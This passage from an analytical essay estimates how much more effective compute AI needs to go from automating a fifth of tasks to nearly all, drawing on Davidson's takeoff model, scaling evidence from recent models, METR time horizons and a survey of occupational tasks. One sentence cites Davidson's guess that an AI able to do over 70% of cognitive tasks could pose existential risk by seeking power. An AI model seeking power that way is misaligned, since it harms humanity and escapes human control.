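| Nothing | 10³² | 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs |
| Halves at the start point | 10³² | 10⁴⁰ | 8 OOMs |
| Halves at 10³⁰ and stays there | 10³⁴ | 10⁴² | 8 OOMs |
| Halves at 10³⁰ and recovers at the start point | 10³⁴ | 10³⁸ | 4 OOMs |

If AI has already reached the start point when returns fall, only the end point moves, so each extra OOM needed for full automation widens the gap by one OOM. This could happen if methods that use little compute are enough for the first fifth of the work but the rest needs compute-intensive training by trial and error.

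If returns fall earlier and stay low, partial and full automation both require more effective compute. The gap between them is again 8 OOMs, because its width depends only on the curve's slope between those two points. Partial automation also takes 2 more OOMs to reach, so the takeoff would start later, in addition to taking longer.

A temporary slump before the start point leaves the gap unchanged. For example, developers might run short of good training data for a few years and then find a new source. Both ends of the gap would move up by 2 OOMs, so the takeoff would start later but span the same amount of effective compute. Someone who measured the slope during the slump and assumed it would last would wrongly double their estimate of the gap.

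In *GATE*, the gap is a fixed fraction of the distance from the largest existing run to full automation, so raising the compute required for full automation also raises the start of the ramp and widens the gap. Epoch AI's range for that requirement goes up to 10⁴¹ FLOP, 4.5 OOMs above the default. Using the top of the range raises the start of the ramp by about 2 OOMs and widens the gap by about 2.5, to 8.4 OOMs. A fall of about 30% in returns from the largest existing run onwards would have the same effect.

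Davidson's estimates are less sensitive than this. Raising the AGI requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ FLOP adds only about 3 OOMs to his best guess for the gap, because the start point rises by the other 5. These are loose judgements rather than a formula, but the difference is large. If disappointing returns led someone to raise the requirement for full automation by 4 OOMs, the gap would widen by about 1.5 OOMs on Davidson's pattern, by 2.2 on *GATE*'s, and by the full 4 if the start point did not move.

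### Why at least one requirement has to change

The gap is the ratio between two training requirements, so it cannot widen if both stay fixed. If returns are then lower than expected on one stretch of the curve between them, they must be higher on another for the curve to reach the same end point.

In an illustration from the *Takeoff speeds report*, AI automates 20% of tasks at 10³¹ FLOP, 50% at 10³⁴ and 100% at 10³⁶. The first three orders of magnitude (OOMs) add 10 percentage points each, and the last two add 25 each. If AI instead reached 50% at 10³², the first OOM would add 30 points and the other four would add 12.5 each. Returns to compute would then fall between 20% and 100% automation instead of rising, but the gap would still be 5 OOMs.

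The curve's shape still affects how long it takes to cross the gap. With the 50% mark at 10³², AI can do half of all tasks 2 OOMs sooner, so for more of the crossing it can help with the research that produces the next OOM. Davidson calls his interpolation between the two ends of the gap a "pretty hacky method", but adds that small changes to the thresholds make little difference to the results.

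This makes it easy to misuse the Full Takeoff Model when studying flatter scaling. The model takes the requirement for AGI and the gap as separate inputs and calculates the start point from them. With Davidson's best guesses, raising the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP moves the start point up to 10³⁶ and leaves the gap at 4 OOMs. Widening the gap to 8 OOMs without changing the requirement moves the start point down to 10²⁸, so a more pessimistic assumption about scaling reduces the compute needed for the first fifth of automation by a factor of 10,000. A user has to change both inputs to represent returns that halve at the start point.

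Even then, widening the gap has a side effect, because the model's code spaces the thresholds below 20% in proportion to the gap. With a requirement of 10⁴⁰ FLOP and a gap of 8 OOMs, the start point is back at 10³², but the compute needed to automate 5% of tasks falls from about 10^30.6 FLOP to 10^29.1. The thresholds for these easy tasks fall only because the hard tasks now need more compute, and this can bring forward the surge of investment that the model predicts once AI shows its economic value.

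### The last few percent

The compute needed for full automation also depends on what counts as full. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform "~all" cognitive tasks, and different readings of "~all" may differ by several OOMs of compute. He seems to have been aware of the problem, since the *Takeoff speeds report* lists a planned appendix on the shape of the task distribution, with the note "maybe there's a tail of tasks?"

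On a straight ramp the definition hardly matters. If each OOM adds 20 percentage points, the last 1% of tasks costs a twentieth of an OOM. But suppose that each OOM instead removes a constant *proportion* of the work that is left. The share of tasks that only humans can do then shrinks as a power μ of effective compute. Writing C₂₀ for the compute at the start point, where that share is 80%:

human-only share = 0.8 × (C/C₂₀)^(−μ)

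OOMs from the start point to a share f = log₁₀[0.8/(1 − f)]/μ

Going from 20% to 90% automation shrinks the human-only share from 80% to 10%, a factor of 8, which takes 0.90/μ OOMs of effective compute. Reaching 99% from 20% takes 1.90/μ OOMs, and reaching 99.9% takes 2.90/μ. Each further tenfold cut in the human-only share takes another 1/μ OOMs, so AI never reaches 100%.

Setting μ ≈ 0.48 puts 99% at 4 OOMs from the start point, to allow comparison with Davidson's estimate. The table also shows what happens if returns are half as good.

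| Share of tasks AI can perform | Straight ramp | Tail, μ = 0.48 | Tail, μ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 OOMs | 0.4 OOMs | 0.9 OOMs |
| 90% | 3.5 OOMs | 1.9 OOMs | 3.8 OOMs |
| 99% | 3.95 OOMs | 4.0 OOMs | 8.0 OOMs |
| 99.9% | 4.0 OOMs | 6.1 OOMs | 12.2 OOMs |
| 100% | 4.0 OOMs | Never | Never |

With μ = 0.48, changing the definition of full automation from 90% to 99.9% more than triples the gap, a bigger effect than halving the returns has. The two effects can also offset each other. Someone who thinks returns are half as good but counts 90% as full automation gets a gap of 3.8 OOMs, nearly the same as the 4 OOMs of someone who assumes the higher returns but requires 99%.

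*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives some reason to expect a tail like this. It derives the same functional form from a plausible picture of work in which long tasks are the hard ones. But it covers only the tasks involved in AI research, and its human-only share shrinks as a power of a general level of AI technology, which has no natural units, rather than as a power of training compute. Its μ therefore cannot go straight into the table.

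The derivation measures each research task by how long a human expert would need for it. It assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. It also assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, so that the share of all working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). Every doubling of the horizon then multiplies the remaining human work by 2^(−k).

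Tadepalli estimates k from human completion times on 96 tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses to measure time horizons. The central value is 1.31, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. At the low end of the range, 0.52, each doubling automates only about 30%.

Turning this into a curve against effective compute takes one more ingredient, the growth of the horizon. If each OOM multiplies the horizon by g, then

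μ = k × log₁₀ g

With k at 1.31, the table's μ of 0.48 corresponds to a horizon that grows 2.3-fold per OOM. If the horizon grew only 1.5-fold per OOM, μ would halve and every distance in the tail column would double. A thicker tail, with more of the work in long tasks, would have the same effect even if the horizon kept growing at the same rate.

Extending this from AI research to the whole economy is a stretch, because plenty of work is hard for AI for reasons other than length, such as needing very high reliability or knowledge that nobody has written down. The tail also can't go on forever, since there is a finite amount of work to do, and if AI can do the hardest of it at all, some finite amount of compute is enough. The "never" in the table comes from the formula. It is more believable that each further nine could take a couple of OOMs more compute.

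The last steps toward full automation may not matter much. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that when AI automates 20% of tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the other 80%, which then have 25% more workers each. By the same arithmetic, automating 90% of tasks leaves ten times as many people for each remaining task, and automating 99% leaves a hundred times as many. If people can retrain for the remaining tasks, an economy at 99% might already look very different from today's, even though the tasks that still need humans would hold it back.

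For some purposes, an even lower threshold matters. Davidson guesses that an AI would probably need to be able to do more than 70% of cognitive tasks before it could pose an existential risk by seeking power. That level is 2.5 OOMs past the start point on the straight ramp but only 0.9 OOMs past it on the curve with μ = 0.48, where halving the returns would add another 0.9 OOMs.

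## What recent models show about capability gained per unit of compute

Davidson judged the returns to compute by looking at models released up to 2022. At that time, nearly all of a language model's training compute went to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They use more runtime compute too, which lets the finished model reason for longer before it answers. Returns may have fallen for one of these uses of compute but not for another.

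### A baseline slope

Comparing models from different years takes a scale that they don't outgrow, and models outgrow most benchmarks within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

benchmark score = σ(m × (S − D))

where S is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, m sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. The fit can compare two models that share no benchmark, as long as other models link them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same approach, but Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

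Ho and colleagues took families of models that share algorithms and data but differ in compute, and fitted a straight line of capability against the logarithm of compute. For three generations of Meta's Llama models, the slope averaged 0.168 capability units per factor of e in compute, or 0.39 units per order of magnitude (OOM). GPT-5 scores 0.84 units higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on this scale and 20 points higher on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points, and an OOM of compute adds about 9. Estimates for the three Llama generations range from 7 to 11 ECI points per OOM.

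This is about as close as anyone outside the leading labs has come to measuring the returns to compute directly, and it is based on twelve models. The newest family, Llama 3.1, has the lowest slope, 40% below Llama 2's. Falling returns would produce this pattern, but Ho and colleagues cannot explain the low figure and trust it less than the other two.

### The disappointment over GPT-4.5

The case for falling returns to pretraining began with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* says that the model used nearly ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and that many people found it underwhelming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier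 generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before.

One possible cause was a shortage of good text. According to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company, the GPT-4.5 team said that data had replaced compute as the main constraint.

The rival interpretation is that GPT-4.5 was a small increase in compute and that OpenAI never finished developing the model. It used one OOM more compute than GPT-4, which is half a normal generation. The increase over 2024's models was even smaller if they had already used a few times GPT-4's compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, adds in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that OpenAI probably hadn't applied RL to GPT-4.5 very effectively, because RL is inconvenient on such a large model. Greenblatt was also unimpressed by xAI's Grok 3, another very large training run, but suspected that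 xAI had weaker algorithms and had made the model smaller than ideal for its compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI might have scaled down even if pretraining still worked. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. New RL methods for training models to reason then let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Applying those methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and more data than OpenAI had time for. The decision therefore shows that RL was a better use of resources than more pretraining in 2025, which is compatible with unchanged returns to pretraining.

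On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gain of 0.49 units. The tenfold increase in compute should have added 0.39 by itself. Two years of algorithmic progress, at the study's estimate of about 0.3 units a year, should have added another 0.6. GPT-4.5 therefore achieved only roughly half of the expected gain of 1.0.

The missing half is about as large as the gain from reasoning training. OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, scores 2.28, 0.51 above GPT-4o. If the same training had raised GPT-4.5's score by as much, it would have reached 2.60, just short of GPT-5's 2.65. The combined gain from pretraining and RL could be smaller or larger than this simple sum. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* cites evidence from open models that RL works much better on models with more pretraining. On balance, the scores are more consistent with GPT-4.5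 being an unfinished model than with a collapse in returns.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models back to GPT-3.5 (described in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied in December with the equivalent curve for Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time at both companies, so pretraining has kept improving. But the curves plot loss against date, so the decline could come from more compute or from better algorithms.

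Kaplan's reply also compares losses with scores on Anthropic's own capability index. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures from it:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither is a reasoning model. That is close to the 9 ECI points that the Llama slope predicts for a tenfold increase in compute, if the two indexes have similar scales and GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4o's compute. o1 gained 15.5 points over GPT-4o with no improvement in loss. People who judged returns by the models released in 2025 were mostly comparing a model with more pretraining to models with more RL.

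Even if a model's loss keeps falling as predicted, its useful abilities may not improve at the same pace. The philosopher Toby Ord imagines a model that has trained on Wikipedia and then trains on an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its prediction errors would keep shrinking, but its practical abilities wouldn't improve. Ord suspects that something similar happens to models that have already trained on most books and can only add more Reddit comments.

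The larger models of 2026 should settle this, but few of the leading models seem to be much larger. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, often considerably less, including RL. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, clarifies that this covers most of the Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000–100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90–165 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, so if training achieved 40% of that, GPT-4.5 took 1–6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

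The exceptions are probably Anthropic's top models. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would make it roughly as large a run as GPT-4.5. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Fable 5.0's successor, Fable 5.1, an ECI score of 164. GPT-4.5's capability of 2.09 converts to an ECI score of about 137. A gain of 27 points would take three OOMs of compute at the Llama slope, but Anthropic seems to have achieved it with little or no increase in physical compute.

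This is good evidence that progress continued during the pause in scaling. We can infer very little from it about what another tenfold increase in pretraining compute would add, because the models' large gains came mainly from better algorithms, data and RL.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The best-known estimate of the slope for RL is Ord's, from October 2025. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, both showing accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, as compute rises about 100-fold. In one chart, letting the model reason for longer raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. In the other, more RL training raises it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

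In a later OpenAI chart, accuracy on another version of the exam rose from 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL compute, from early in o1's training to the end of o3's. Ord also checked indirectly whether an OOM of RL compute is worth half an OOM of runtime compute. If it is, o1 should need about three times as much reasoning to match o3, because o3 had ten times as much RL compute. OpenAI's charts show about that ratio on several benchmarks.

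Ord then compares RL with pretraining, using other researchers' estimate that 1,000 times the runtime compute improves performance about as much as 100 times the training compute. Combining this with the ratio between RL and runtime compute, an order of magnitude more RL is worth only a third of an order of magnitude more pretraining. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would then take a million times as much RL.

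The half-an-OOM figure is reasonably well supported for OpenAI's models of that period, although the training curves cover only one exam and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts. The comparison with pretraining is weaker because it combines two ratios, and their errors multiply.

Other data suggest a smaller difference. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt compares o1-preview, o1 and o3, each of which probably had about ten times as much RL as the one before. On AIME and on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, each beat its predecessor by about one standard deviation of human performance. Greenblatt thinks an OOM of pretraining gave about the same improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But RL should do best in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers.

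A broader index gives a figure in between. In the table above, o3 scores 6.5 points higher than o1 with nearly the same pretraining loss. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the difference is 0.23 units, or 5.5 points. An OOM of RL was therefore worth about 0.6–0.7 OOMs of pretraining at the Llama slope. Some of o3's gain probably came from better training methods, so the figure for RL compute alone should be lower, perhaps not far above Ord's figure of one third. The RL curve looks flatter than the pretraining curve by a factor of between 1.5 and 3.

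Even so, RL at first improved models with little extra compute, because developers had been using so little for it. In Ord's illustration, o1's RL added 1% to the compute used for pretraining, and o3's added 10%. The table extends this calculation.

| Tenfold increase in RL compute | Total training compute grows | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% of pretraining | 1.09-fold | 0.04 |
| From 10% to equal | 1.8-fold | 0.26 |
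| From equal to 10 times | 5.5-fold | 0.74 |
| From 10 to 100 times | 9.2-fold | 0.96 |

If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same capability, the gain per OOM of total training compute is about 20 times lower in the third row than in the first, even though the returns on RL itself have not changed. A capability curve drawn through the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 would have had a very steep slope that could not last.

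An xAI chart from July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord concluded that developers would soon be unable to scale up RL without adding substantially to total training compute. Greenblatt had written in May 2025 that the next two or three tenfold increases in RL compute would probably keep giving steady gains, but that progress might slow once RL had used up the available compute.

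The frontier has not visibly slowed since. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 on the ECI in 2026, 16 points above GPT-5. By the Llama slope, that gain is nearly the size of a GPT generation, and nobody increased training compute a million-fold to achieve it. Ord's slope was therefore a poor guide to how fast models would improve. The gain doesn't refute the slope, which describes doing more RL with the same methods, because developers changed their methods.

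### The slope in units of human skill

Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) within a profession, and also allows three times as many copies to run at 1.25 times the speed. These units are more useful than points on an index, which don't show how close AI is to doing a job. In a profession of two million people, someone 1 SD above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone 3 SD above it ranks about 2,700th.

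The main evidence comes from exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. The average gain is 1.2 SD, and Greenblatt puts the difference in compute between the models at 1–1.5 OOMs, so the exams alone imply 0.8–1.2 SD per OOM. The correlation between brain size and IQ suggests a steeper slope of 2–6 SD per OOM, and AlphaGo Zero's progress through the human range at Go suggests 2–4. Greenblatt gives these two comparisons less weight than the language models and says the result has "huge error bars".

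These rates of SD gained per OOM can replace the part of Davidson's calculation that used brain sizes to put the step from an IQ of 45 to one of 155 at about 2 OOMs. That step is 110 points, or 7.3 SD, which takes 6 OOMs at 1.2 SD per OOM and 9 at 0.8. Davidson's narrower range, from 70 to 125, takes 3 OOMs at 1.2 SD per OOM. Replacing 2.5 OOMs with 6 in the brain-size row of evidence raises Davidson's weighted average from 4.2 to 4.9.

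The conversion is probably too low. People who take the LSAT or AP calculus are more alike than the general population, so 1 SD among them is a smaller step than 1 SD of IQ. AI is also better at exams than at most of what people do at work. Greenblatt expects progress to be slower than the SD model predicts near the top of the human range, where AI has historically advanced more slowly. A slowdown there would come late in the gap, where it would add the most OOMs per task.

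### The slope in units of task length

Another estimate uses METR's time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots these horizons against Epoch AI's compute estimates and finds that they grow about fivefold for each OOM of training compute. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.73, and it leaves out o1, o3 and several other leading models that lack compute estimates. Using only GPT models gives a closer fit and a lower figure, 3.2-fold, but from only four data points.

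The title includes "kind of" because later models had better algorithms as well as more compute. Ho and colleagues offer a way to separate the two effects. They find that a model's time horizon grows by a factor of e^3.69 for each unit of capability. The Llama slope of 0.39 units per OOM then implies a 4.2-fold increase in time horizon per OOM of compute, with algorithms held constant. But METR's data include no Llama models, so this estimate assumes that the same relationship between capability and time horizon holds for them.

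These figures provide a value that Tadepalli's model of AI research needs, the growth of the horizon per OOM (g). In the model, going from 20% to 99% automation takes 1.90/μ OOMs, where μ = k × log₁₀ g. A lower k means more of the work is in long tasks. The table uses Tadepalli's central and lowest values for k.

| Horizon growth per OOM | OOMs from 20% to 99%, k = 1.31 | OOMs from 20% to 99%, k = 0.52 |
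|---|---|---|
| 5-fold (all models) | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| 4.2-fold (Llama slope) | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| 3.2-fold (GPT models) | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 2.2-fold (all models, corrected) | 4.2 | 10.5 |

The last row shows the result if algorithms supplied half of the growth in effective compute among the models in the fivefold fit. Each OOM of physical compute would then have come with another OOM from software, so the increase per effective OOM would be a factor of the square root of five.

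With the central k, the gap for AI research is 2–4 OOMs, no wider than Davidson's estimate for the whole economy. Using the low k instead multiplies every figure by 2.5, a bigger effect than any change in slope in the table. So for AI research, the spread of task lengths matters more than whether an OOM multiplies the horizon by three or by five.

ECI points can't be converted in the same way, because nobody knows which scores correspond to automating 20% and 100% of tasks. At 9 points per OOM, a gap of 4 OOMs would span about 37 points, but that range could start at almost any score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

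### Steady progress per year can hide falling returns

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, around the time that reasoning models appeared. The change may be partly noise, since the method Ho and colleagues use to detect accelerations gave false alarms in 38% of simulations that had none. But the index certainly hasn't slowed. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against an earlier trend of about 14 points a year. (The record looks more abrupt than it was. Epoch AI had just changed its method, as *Our latest work*, its list of publications, notes, and GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 to 169.)

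None of this shows that returns to compute have held up, because a yearly trend combines two things:

points per year = points per OOM × OOMs per year

Suppose effective compute grew by 1 OOM a year before April 2024, so each OOM added 8 points to the index. If it kept growing at that rate, each OOM now adds 15 points, and the curve has become steeper. If growth sped up to 2 OOMs a year, each OOM adds 7.5 points, about the same as before. If it sped up to 3 OOMs a year, each OOM adds only 5 points, and a given gain on the index takes 60% more OOMs than at the old slope.

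Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, or 0.6 and 0.5 OOMs. That money also pays for experiments and for serving customers, and Anthropic's training runs have stayed small, so most of the growth in effective compute must have come from software. Estimates of software progress, however, depend on the assumed slope of capability against compute. Ho and colleagues get a fourfold improvement in algorithms per year with Llama 2's slope and a 20-fold improvement with Llama 3.1's. Both estimates use the same capability data, which fit a flat curve with fast software progress as well as they fit a steep curve with slow software progress.

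Better algorithms can also change how quickly capability rises with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations, the move to the transformer architecture and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023. Both improve efficiency more at larger scales. Some apparent software progress may therefore be a return to compute that appears only in large enough training runs and would not show up in families of small models.

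The most useful evidence would be a new set of models like the Llama families, trained with a 2026 recipe at several sizes up to the frontier. Varying pretraining and RL compute separately would show how capability scales with each. Training another set with a 2023 recipe would show whether newer methods raise capability by the same amount at every scale or change how fast it grows with compute, though few developers would pay to train an obsolete model at full scale.

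It would be much cheaper for labs to disclose how much compute they used. OpenAI and Anthropic could add each model's compute to the loss curves they have already published, so that the horizontal axis shows compute instead of dates. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, and a breakdown by model would show how much went to pretraining, RL and generating training data. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) finds that benchmark accuracy rises with compute and that newer models beat older ones at the same compute, but it has to leave out many of the best models because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they used.

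## How far apart easy and hard work tasks lie

The gap depends on how widely tasks vary in difficulty as well as on the returns to compute. At 9 index points per order of magnitude (OOM), the gap is almost 9 OOMs if the hardest valuable work lies 80 points above the easiest fifth, and a little over 2 if it lies 20 points above. Davidson had so little data on this spread that he added 2 OOMs to the benchmark figures to allow for the variety of real work. Researchers have since had AI attempt thousands of realistic work tasks.

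### A survey of text-based work

The broadest test is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. It began with the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 18,786 occupational tasks and kept the 11,768 for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks. In one, a waiter has to write out three bills by hand, splitting a half-price plate of calamari between two of them. Another is to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

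Forty-one models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation then scored the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's.

Mertens and colleagues published the first version of the study in March 2026, with 17,205 ratings. The July revision has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Of these ratings, 60% were 7 or higher, 49.7% were 8 or higher, and 27% were 9.

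Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The study measures success in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of scoring 7 or better by 0.27 (0.31 in the March version). A drop of 0.27 would take a 60% success rate to 53%. In about half of the 22 job families, the effect of length was too small to distinguish from zero.

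On a flat curve, AI improves gradually at everything at once, which is the "rising tide" of the title. If success fell steeply with length, progress would be a "crashing wave", and AI would go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding within a short time.

### From 65% to 95%

To measure the speed of progress, Mertens and colleagues fitted an equation to the best models of each quarter:

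log-odds of success = α + δ × years − β × log₁₀(task length)

The estimated values are 0.308 for β and 0.411 for δ, so AI's log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year at every task length. At a fixed success rate, the length of task AI can do doubles every β × log₁₀ 2 / δ years, or 2.7 months.

This is slower progress than it sounds, because on such a flat curve, a model that can handle tasks twice as long has barely improved. The table shows this for a task of fixed length.

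| Success rate | Gain in log-odds | Doublings of task length | Years, July estimates | Years, March estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% to 80% | 0.77 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 80% to 95% | 1.56 | 16.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.65 | 17.8 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Going from 65% to 95% takes 25 doublings, or almost six years. The March version gave a doubling time of 3.8 months instead of 2.7, but its times in the table are only slightly longer because its curve was also steeper. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates.

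By their equation, the best models of mid-2025 succeeded 65% of the time on tasks that take a person about 13 hours. At the same pace, they would reach 80% in mid-2027, 92% at the start of 2030, 95% in 2031 and 99% in 2035. This fits the study's own projection, which is 88–97% for most tasks by 2030 and near-perfect results, at the quality of an average worker, by 2035. (The March version projected 80–95% by 2029.)

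Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because growth in compute and algorithms may slow. It doesn't look like one so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at least as fast since August 2025 as before, and the survey tested models without tools, so it leaves out much of the improvement since then.

### Two explanations for a 70% success rate

The survey's implications for the gap depend on why AI fails. Suppose AI succeeds on 70% of tasks of some length. It might always succeed on 70% of them and always fail on the other 30%, or it might have a 70% chance of success on each one.

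In the first case, the success rate is the share of tasks that AI can perform, and the flat curve means that difficulty varies greatly for reasons other than length. Going from 20% to 95% requires a rise of 4.3 in log-odds, which would take 10.5 years at the survey's pace. At about 1 OOM of effective compute a year, this part of the gap alone would be more than 10 OOMs, far above Davidson's 4.

In the second case, a task becomes automatable when AI succeeds at it reliably enough, say 95% of the time. Tasks would then reach that threshold at nearly the same time. In early 2024 the equation gave a 67% success rate on six-minute tasks and 44% on five-day tasks, and 98% of the survey's tasks fall between those lengths. The difference is 0.95 in log-odds, which is 2.3 years of progress, or about 2.3 OOMs. AI would take a long time to reach the threshold, but most of that time would pass before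 the gap's start point.

The same flat curve is compatible with a gap of 2 orders of magnitude or of 10. The true gap is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't determine where from the published results. Running each model several times on the same tasks would help, because a model that fails at random will sometimes succeed on a retry, while one that lacks an ability will keep failing.

The survey may also exaggerate the distance to full automation. The evaluators didn't rate any human answers, so nobody knows how a competent worker would have scored. If the evaluators would have rejected 10% of good human answers, AI would match people at 90% and might never reach 95%, even if it could do every task as well as a competent worker.

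### METR's steeper curve

METR, whose time horizons appeared in the last section, found a much stronger effect of length for software and research tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* times human experts on each task and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ[β × (log h − log t)]

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and h is the model's time horizon. The success rate falls faster with task length when β is larger.

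Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data and found that the log-odds of success fall by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times the drop in their own survey. Individual models may have steeper curves. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a model's horizon at 80% success is about a quarter of its horizon at 50%, which implies a drop of 2.3 per tenfold increase. The 1.08 figure may be lower because pooling strong and weak models flattens the curve. A model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 43% of ten-hour tasks with the survey's slope, 25% with a slope of 1.08, and 9% with a slope of 2.3.

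Each doubling of the time horizon raises success rates much more on a curve that steep. METR's horizons have doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, with a slope of 2.3, a task would go from 65% to 95% success in one to two years, compared with nearly six years in the survey.

Even in software, difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. They found that it does over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute METR's finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

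Mertens and colleagues rule out two simple explanations for why length matters so much more in METR's tests. Dropping METR's shortest tasks only reduces the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the survey's task lengths could flatten its curve, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. Their preferred explanation is that METR's tasks have answers that are more clear-cut, whereas most office work has many acceptable ones.

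The survey's format is another likely reason. Evaluators estimated that the leadership programme would take a week, but the model only had to write a 700-word outline. Writing a plausible outline is much easier than doing the work, whereas in a programming task all of the code has to run. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit would, if anything, hurt models on long tasks and make the curve steeper. That is true if evaluators expected a full week's output, but they may well have judged the answer as an outline.

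This matters for Tadepalli's estimate of the gap in AI research, which assumes a sharp cut-off at AI's time horizon. That assumption is roughly right for software, but judging by the survey, it doesn't hold for most office work.

### Larger models and newer models

The survey also found that the advantage of larger models shrinks as tasks get longer, while the advantage of newer models stays about the same. Models with more than 100 billion parameters beat smaller ones by about 10 percentage points on ten-minute tasks, but by less than 6 on tasks that take a working week. Models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by 8 or 9 points at both lengths. The pattern holds when Mertens and colleagues account for size and date together.

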